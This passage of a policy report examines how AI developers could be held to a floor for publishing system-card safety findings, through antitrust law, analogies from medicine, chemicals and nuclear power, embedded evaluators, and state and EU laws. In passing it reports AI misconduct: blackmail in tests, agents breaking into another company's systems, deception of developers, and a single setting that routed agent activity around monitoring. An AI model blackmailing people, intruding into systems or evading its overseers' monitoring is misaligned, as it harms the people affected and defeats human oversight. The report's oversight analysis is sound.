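The White House accord bears more directly on disclosure, because its signatories could use their promised regular meetings to agree on a reporting template. The promise arguably lowers the antitrust risk. The companies would be meeting with the president's encouragement and for a purpose they had stated publicly, so it would be hard to call the meetings a secret conspiracy. The Justice Department would also look odd suing companies for doing what the president had asked.

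The argument that federal approval protects the accord is weak against private plaintiffs. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because they had not followed the specific procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. The accord is not a statute and contains no exemption. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) concludes that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns and points to the suits already filed over pacing.

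Much of the legal risk depends on what else the companies discuss. If the signatories discussed reporting standards and the speed of development at the same meeting, plaintiffs could present the standards as part of a plan to slow development. Companies that want a disclosure floor therefore have good reason to negotiate it separately, with its own minutes and lawyers.

### The European position

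Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows those whose benefits outweigh the harm if consumers get a fair share of the benefits. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally falls outside the prohibition if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A recommended disclosure template could easily meet those conditions, but a binding minimum would need a closer look at its effects. The guidelines allow binding sustainability standards under certain conditions, including that companies remain free to exceed them. A disclosure floor could reasonably copy that condition.

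The European Commission has severely punished agreements to limit disclosure. In April 2025 it fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million over a cartel on the recycling of old cars. Among other things, the companies had agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled or how much recycled material their new cars contained. The Commission found that they wanted to keep buyers from considering recycling when choosing a car, because such buyers would have put pressure on the companies to do more than the law required.

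## How a voluntary floor could be checked and enforced

Developers can probably agree lawfully on a disclosure floor, but the agreement will hold only if someone is likely to notice and punish a breach. Medicine, the chemical industry and nuclear power have all tried to hold companies to standards that the law did not fully enforce. Results varied widely, depending largely on who could punish a breach and how much the enforcer could see.

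### Journal editors and unregistered trials

A drug company that runs ten trials of a medicine can publish the three that went well and leave the rest unpublished. Doctors who read the journals will then overrate the medicine. Registration makes this harder. Whoever runs a trial records its design in a public database before the first patient enrolls, so anyone can later ask what happened to the trial.

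Since 1997, the United States had required registration only for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases* reports that in mid-2004 the Food and Drug Administration found that the drug industry had registered only 66% of the trials the law covered. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, had registered 95% of its own.

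That September the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of editors from leading journals, announced that its members would refuse to publish unregistered trials. From 1 July 2005, new trials had to register before enrolling patients, and ongoing trials had to register by 13 September. The main American register grew 73%, from 13,153 trials in May 2005 to 22,714 in October, and held more than 40,000 by 2007. Worldwide, Viergever (2015) counted 3,294 new registrations in 2004 and 23,384 in 2013. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found that registrations in a Japanese register peaked around the September deadline, then dropped below 40 a month for about two and a half years. The timing leaves little doubt that the editors caused the surge.

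Journal editors could refuse to publish unregistered trials, but they did not always do so. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials published in ten leading journals were unregistered. Some companies also registered trials without saying much about them. Four drug companies accounted for the industry entries that gave only a nonspecific name for the treatment, although such entries became less common during 2005. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, recalls that the drug industry at first resisted registration as burdensome and bad for competition. AI developers could make both objections to a disclosure floor.

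The editors had less success with CONSORT, which is more like STREAM because it is a checklist of what a trial report should contain. More than 600 journals endorse it. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. For example, these reports were 81% more likely to explain properly how the researchers had kept staff from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. None of the evaluations was a randomized experiment, and journals that endorse a checklist may be more careful anyway. Three of the five researchers also run the CONSORT group. Even so, they concluded that reporting remained inadequate, and partly blamed journals for not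 making clear to authors whether they had to follow the checklist.

In medicine, the editors could enforce their rule because researchers and drug companies badly wanted to publish in their journals. AI has no such gatekeeper, since developers publish system cards on their own websites. The nearest equivalent may be the cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models. Each could decline to list a model that has no card, but it would have to decide alone, because a joint refusal could be an illegal boycott. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models and may not want to set a rule that their own products might break.

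AI developers could copy registration more easily than the editors' power. Before testing a model, a developer could publish a list of planned tests. If the list included a blackmail scenario and the card had no blackmail rate, readers would see the gap. Registration would make it harder to leave a planned test out of the card because of its result, though it would not expose unregistered tests.

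### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry had a problem in the 1980s that AI developers may recognize, which was that the public judged every company by the worst. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 its trade association created Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. (Trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe, according to Jennifer Nash, who compared such codes.)

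The program consisted of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the program, but had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They could do this because federal law has required larger factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not the owner belongs to any program. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated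 what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level, and averaged the scores for each company. They then compared the yearly improvement of members (130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996) with that of non-members.

Companies with worse records for their type of business were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members improved no faster than before the program existed. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned the public's attention to the companies outside it.

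The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that test has little power because it can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than others, which would make them look dirtier. Neither analysis showed any benefit from membership.

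King and Lenox call the danger a "smoke screen", because once every member displays the same badge, outsiders can't easily tell which companies have changed and which have only signed. They concluded that a program like this probably needs explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who can investigate a company. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that by 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification.

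In this case, the trade association could have imposed the sanction but did not. The Frontier Model Forum, its direct equivalent in AI, has no published procedure for removing members. The study was possible because of the emissions register, and AI has no equivalent. A researcher who wanted to know whether Forum members' models deceive users less often than other models would have to run all the tests herself.

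### Nuclear inspectors, insurers and the regulator

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Roughly every two years it sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The inspectors watch operators at work, read records and interview staff. Many of them come from other companies' plants, so they know where problems tend to go unnoticed. The institute does not publish its reports, but it grades each plant and shares the grades with the chief executives of the member companies, so those with weak plants are embarrassed in front of their peers.

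A poor grade also costs money. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires the companies it covers to belong to the institute and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant reinforces both pressures. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of the institute and judged it highly successful, called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute has twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the commission inspected the plant itself and then ordered a shutdown.

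The institute had other advantages. It dealt with fewer companies than Responsible Care did, and regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that admitted a weakness to its peers was unlikely to lose customers to them. AI developers compete hard, and no AI body inspects its members. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would be a step in that direction, but without federal oversight they would have an equivalent of the institute and none of the commission. Nuclear inspection also encourages candor only among insiders. Inspectors enforcing a disclosure floor would have to publish what they found, or at least confirm that the company had.

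### Outside scores

AI developers face weaker checks than nuclear plants, and most of the possible checks are at an early stage or exist only as proposals. These checks differ most in whether they could reveal an adverse finding that a company had left out of its system card.

| Means | Level of the floor it can check | Could it reveal an omitted finding? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scoring | Publication and coverage | Rarely, by testing the released model | A bad grade |
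| Evaluators inside the company | All three | Yes, if they see the test records and can publish | A critical report |
| Forfeitable bond | Any level that someone else can verify | No | The deposit |
| Conditions set by buyers and insurers | Publication and coverage; candor through contracts | Mostly after something goes wrong | Lost sales, damages or insurance cover |
| Federal Trade Commission | Any level the company has promised | Yes, but late | Legal orders, then fines |

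Outside scorers, such as the Future of Life Institute, can tell when a card is missing or skips a topic, but they can't tell a careful omission from a clean result. A bad grade also has little consequence for a developer. xAI signed the White House accord two months after its F, alongside companies with much better grades. Scores would matter more if someone with power over developers used them, as journal editors used the trial registers.

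### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessment is the closest thing AI has to nuclear inspection. Independent evaluators work in a developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees who do the same kind of work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) describes the two assessments that had taken place by then. In March, one person from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting would route an agent's activity around the monitoring, a flaw it thought outsiders would be very unlikely to spot. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but they could not question the model involved.

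Evaluators with this access could check a system card for candor by reading the records of the company's tests, talking to the people who ran them, and comparing both with the published card. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to see results from versions of a model that exist only during training, which would cover findings like Apollo Research's about the early version of Claude Opus 4.

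Nobody has yet given embedded evaluators this task. The proposal is mainly about the risks of AI that companies use internally, and the evaluators could do that job well without reading a system card. But the addition would be small, since their report could include one sentence on whether the company's latest card left out any serious finding they knew of.

The value of that sentence depends on who controls publication. Charnock and colleagues set out four options:

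- The public hears nothing, not even that an assessment took place.
- The evaluators disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment but no findings.
- They publish a summary of their findings, the access they had and the limits of their work.
- They publish a detailed report that includes the evidence.

The second option may do harm, because customers may take an assessment alone as a good sign. Under the third or fourth, the contract could still include an exit clause letting the developer block the findings and disclose only that the assessment happened. Charnock and colleagues note that such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but a company would use it precisely when the findings were bad, which would defeat the purpose of a disclosure floor. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not merely unflattering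 findings, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions.

The two existing reports fell short of this. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the assessment, and METR's report covering its work at Anthropic does not mark every place where it left out supporting context.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk staff. His proposed limits on redaction are close to those Charnock and colleagues recommend, but his would let the company withhold commercially sensitive material, a term that caused problems in the Seoul commitments. In October OpenAI was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer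 Trump's calls for the industry to police itself* (2026).

Inspectors who work inside a company may grow friendly with it or hope to be hired there. Rotating them and making them wait before joining a developer would help, but few people are qualified for the job. Banking and nuclear power also rely on resident inspectors. At least two work at every American nuclear plant, but they are government employees whom the plant cannot remove. A developer that voluntarily hosts evaluators also risks bad findings, while a rival that refuses avoids that risk. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage companies from taking part.

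### Bonds, buyers and insurers

Developers could make breaches more expensive by each depositing money with an independent trustee and forfeiting it if they broke the rules. If the deposit were $100 million, a company that released a frontier model without a card would almost certainly lose it. But a company that omitted a finding outsiders had a one-in-ten chance of discovering would have an expected loss of only $10 million, and the gains from a successful launch could easily exceed that.

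A bond therefore suits the publication level, where the trustee only has to check whether a card was published on time. It could backfire at the candor level, because a company that discovered an omission in an old card would have a large financial incentive to keep quiet. To reduce that incentive, the rules could let a company that corrects its own card keep most of its deposit. Forfeited deposits should not go to competitors, who would then profit from accusing each other.

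A bond also cannot penalize a company that never pays in. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a different incentive, under which only developers that report safety information receive what the others report, such as newly discovered risks and safeguards. This rewards joining, but a member could still report selectively.

Large customers have more leverage, at least in principle. A bank could enforce publication by refusing to buy a model without a system card, and coverage by requiring results on particular topics. To enforce candor, it could make the developer promise in the contract that it has disclosed every serious adverse finding it knows of. If the model later caused a loss, the bank could sue and demand the developer's internal test records. An insurer could ask a developer whether it has disclosed all such findings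 before covering it, and refuse to pay if the answer proved false.

Customers and insurers would usually learn of an omission only after something had gone wrong. Customers also care mainly about their own losses and may not ask whether the model could help someone make a weapon. They have even less leverage when one developer clearly has the best model. The nuclear insurer relies on the institute's inspections, but an AI insurer has no comparable source of information. Regular reports from embedded evaluators could become one.

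### The Federal Trade Commission

Under American law against deceptive business practices, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks a public promise, even a voluntary one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the White House accord could become enforceable in this way because the companies signed it publicly. But the accord contains no promise to publish anything, so a missing system card would not break it. The 2023 White House commitments, or a company's own statement that it publishes a card with every major model, would give the commission a stronger basis for action.

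Unlike outside scorers, the commission can demand documents and testimony. It is already investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices, and the law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects it to use that power in the investigation. Officials could find a blackmail test in a company's files, but they would need a reason to look. A case can also take years, by which time customers may have moved on to a later model. For a first offense the commission usually obtains an order to stop, and fines generally follow only if the company breaks it.

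It would also have to show that the company had misled people. A card that reports a few alignment tests and omits the others may be misleading, but the company could argue that it never claimed the card was complete. A floor could remove that argument by requiring each card to state that it includes every serious adverse finding known to the company. If that statement were false, it would be a fairly ordinary case of deception.

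This route only works against companies that make promises. A developer that says nothing about its safety tests has no promise to break, while one that publishes a 300-page card gives investigators a lot to check. Company lawyers may respond by making promises vaguer. The Cato Institute is concerned instead that the accord puts no limits on the government's role as enforcer. The accord doesn't say who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit, or what the penalties are, so officials are free to punish companies they dislike.

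### The case that self-policing fails

Many critics doubt that any of this can replace legislation. David Robinson, who helped lead safety work at OpenAI until he resigned in 2026, told the Associated Press that the White House accord "is no substitute for hard law". He said the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission who now co-directs the AI Now Institute, said self-regulation had consistently "failed to work". Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned in the same Los Angeles Times article that companies could put undue pressure on evaluators they had hired themselves. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, reached a similar conclusion in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, citing research that found voluntary codes rarely produce real accountability without outside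 audits or sanctions.

Responsible Care supports the critics, though some of their other evidence is less relevant. The ITU's cited research includes a review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, but a principle such as fairness is much harder to enforce than a duty to publish a named test result on the day of release. Medicine is a better comparison for a disclosure floor. There, a private group of editors achieved in months what a federal law had failed to achieve in seven years, and the sanction mattered more than whether the government imposed it.

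The editors still left gaps, and Congress extended the legal duty to register in 2007. They also had an advantage that nobody in AI has, because they could withhold something companies wanted. In AI, lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission can force a developer to hand over its test records, but both get their power from law and usually act late. Embedded evaluators could see the records in time, but apart from the audits that a few new laws require, they are there at the company's invitation, which it can withdraw.

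## The legal minimums and what they leave to the industry

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required any company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to summarize the results of its tests for catastrophic risk when it releases a new frontier model. New York and Illinois have since passed close copies of the law, and the European Union has its own rules.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The law he signed on 29 September 2025, SB 53, adopts key elements of their report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor.

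*California SB 53* (2025), available in full from AGORA, covers any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. By the day it deploys the model, the developer must publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. This would fit on half a page, and most of it could come from a 2019 model card.

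A developer counts as a "large frontier developer" and must publish more if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Its report has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. A system card containing this information counts as the report. The company must also publish the framework and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

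The voluntary commitments left open what counts as deploying a model. The law defines it as making the model available to a third party for use, whatever the company calls the release. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google's "experimental" release would have counted as deployment, and publishing its card 22 days later would have been illegal. A preview for selected partners probably counts too, unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

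Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Extortion is one of the listed crimes, but blackmailing one engineer is far below the threshold for harm. Anthropic would therefore have had to publish Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate only if its framework had made that test part of its assessment of catastrophic risk. Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version might also have stayed private, because the report only has to state the extent of outsiders' involvement.

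Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These documents are exempt from public-records requests, and the public will see only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident, but not in a test designed to elicit that behavior, so a company could find serious deception in its tests and have no duty to report it to anyone.

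Developers may redact a published document only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

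The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that skips its report faces no fine under this law. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the state had a one-in-ten chance of discovering an omitted result, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. Employees could make discovery more likely, because the law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a violation to the attorney general.

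### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the result as closer to California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same words as SB 53 to define who must publish, what they must publish and what they may redact.

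New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and fines repeat violators up to $3 million. The final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

Two other provisions matter more for a disclosure floor. The first requires large developers to file a statement with the office, which will publish a list of those that have done so, letting outsiders see which companies accept that the law covers them. The second allows the office to consider additional publication requirements, so officials could ask for fuller public reports without new legislation. A reporting template that developers already used would be an obvious model for those reports.

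Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's list of contents and also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. This would help projects like Ghosh and colleagues' collection of test results. But the act sets no common tests or fields, so software could gather two companies' results and still be unable to compare them.

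The larger addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company published, although the company can forbid copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, whereas auditors under the White House accord report only to the board. Missing an audit carries the same fines as other violations, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

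Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from self-reporting to verification. An auditor could find a catastrophic-risk result that the company had left out of its public report, and no other American law gives outsiders regular access to such results. But auditors check compliance with the act, so a company that omitted a blackmail rate would pass if its framework didn't treat blackmail as a catastrophic risk. It is also uncertain who will do the audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the 2028 date gives the field about a year and a half to develop the expertise.

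Lawyers disagree on how well the three laws fit together. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common template. The second view better fits the laws' publication requirements, since one system card with machine-readable summaries could satisfy all three states.

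### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still binds it.

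The code calls for more detail than the American laws, but most of that detail goes to the regulator. Signatories must keep technical documentation for at least ten years and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies that build on the model should normally get the information they need within 14 days. The code only recommends publishing the documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

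Providers of the most advanced models also send the AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks and safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft that developers can adapt to meet the code and SB 53, shows what this involves. The company always assesses four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control includes deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals, so a blackmail test would fit more naturally here than under California's definition. But the METR draft's summary commits the company to publishing summaries of its framework and reports only "as necessary". Under the code, companies may also remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

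The Act does require every provider to publish a summary of the content it used for training. The summary is useful because companies are unusually secretive about their training data, but it doesn't cover safety tests.

The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is at least 15 times California's maximum.

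### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government could override the state laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

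An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Illinois passed its law after the order, and as of autumn 2026 neither Congress nor a court appears to have overridden any of the three laws. If Congress overrode them without requiring publication itself, American developers would again be publishing voluntarily.

### Which levels of the floor the laws reach

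| Law | Publication | Coverage | Candor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, by the day of deployment | Partly: catastrophic risks, using tests that each company chooses | Partly: a summary of those results, and no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same | Same, but officials may add publication duties | Same |
| Illinois SB 315, mostly from 2027 | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | Same, with yearly audits from 2028 |
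| EU AI Act and code | Training-data summary; safety summaries only where necessary | Four named risks, mostly for the regulator | Mostly to the regulator |
| Left to voluntary agreement | Models and companies outside the thresholds | Shared tests, alignment, bias and other lesser harms | Adverse findings outside catastrophic risk |

The most important gap is the lack of comparable tests. Each large developer sets its own danger thresholds and chooses how to assess them, so Anthropic and OpenAI can both comply fully while grading biological risk on different scales.

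The state laws also cover alignment findings, the results that hurt Anthropic most in May 2025, only when a company links them to a catastrophe. A developer that shortened its alignment chapter to a page would probably break no state law.

A company that builds a strong model with less than 10²⁶ operations does not have to produce a report in any of the three states, however many people use the model. If OpenAI released another model like GPT-4.1 without a card, it could say that the model was below the threshold, and outsiders might be unable to check because the laws do not make it publish the computing power it used. California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year and must consider how easily outsiders can verify who is covered. A state attorney general may also struggle to collect a fine from Chinese developers with little presence in the United States.

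### Anthropic's proposal to require system cards

In July 2025, Anthropic called for a law that would make system cards compulsory in its two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. A covered company would publish its safety framework, and with each new model or substantial new capability it would publish a system card summarizing its tests, their results and the safeguards its framework required. It could redact trade secrets, other confidential business information and anything that would endanger public safety or the model's security, but it would have to identify each redaction and briefly justify it. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations that the company did not correct within 30 days.

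Anthropic suggested covering companies with about $100 million in yearly revenue, or about $1 billion in spending on research or capital projects, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025).

Anthropic did not want to rely on voluntary disclosure, mainly because companies can stop. It argued in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that a law would ensure that disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful". *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that the company repeated the point when SB 53 was about to take effect, saying the law would keep such commitments from being "abandoned quietly later". Anthropic also expected the reports to help policymakers decide whether they needed stronger rules.

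In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel noted that some developers, including Anthropic, had weakened their pledges to pause, which supports the worry about withdrawal. A legal duty also addresses the prisoner's dilemma directly, because each covered developer knows that its covered competitors must publish too.

The proposal had weaknesses as a floor. Its definition of catastrophic risk covered weapons, as well as models acting against their developers' intentions, but did not mention cyberattacks by people using a model. Its grace period was also so generous that Google would probably not have been penalized for its delay with the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. The penalty sections of the three state laws include no such period.

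Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it already published longer cards than its competitors and would have had to change less. It has since asked for more than disclosure. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state and local governments, told WIRED (2026) that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

### Incumbents, frozen methods and the order of events

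Much of Silicon Valley opposed the California and New York laws, arguing that they would stifle the AI boom. One version of this objection is that rules favor incumbents, because a company with hundreds of safety and legal staff can easily do the work, while a smaller rival has to take people off its product. Andrew Ferguson expressed the same suspicion when he warned about "moat digging."

The objection is weak against the publication duties. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to produce only the half-page report, which costs far less than training a model above the computing threshold. The revenue test may even favor newcomers, since a startup that has raised billions of dollars but sells little would be exempt from the fuller report. Anthropic's spending test could have covered such a startup.

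The objection is stronger against audits and fees. Illinois requires a company just above the revenue threshold to pay for a full audit every year, and Illinois and New York each charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the state's law. The objection also applies to the standards the laws rely on, because each large developer's framework must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest companies have the most influence over those practices.

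Another objection is that law would freeze methods that are still changing. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) reported that Anthropic warned against rigid government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months. The state laws largely avoid this problem by not prescribing any test. If the virology test on which o3 and o1 scored the same became useless, no one would have to amend a statute. But this also leaves companies without comparable results. To require a shared list of tests, lawmakers would have to accept some risk of freezing it or let a standards body revise it.

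A good argument for letting voluntary templates come first is that developers can try one, find out which questions produce empty answers, and change it in weeks. Lawmakers can then adopt the parts that work. SB 53 came about partly this way. California's legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislature made almost the same finding. Both laws also took the terms "system card" and "model card" from the industry, and their rule about explaining changes to a framework resembles the one in the Seoul commitments, with a 30-day deadline added. Several features of SB 53 match Anthropic's proposal, including justified redactions and keeping documents for five years, but the bill was already before the legislature in January 2025, so it is hard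 to tell who borrowed from whom.

Lawmakers who wait for industry practice can copy only what companies have already done. States wrote safety frameworks into law, which were common by 2025, but did not require deception tests with comparable results, which were not. STREAM has no clear adopter more than a year after publication, so a legislature that waited for the industry to settle on a template could wait a long time.

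The state laws also give voluntary agreements some legal force, because a large developer can be fined for not following its own framework. If a group of developers promised in their frameworks to publish the results of a shared set of loss-of-control tests with every release, a company that broke the promise could face legal action by an attorney general as well as bad press. A company could still remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
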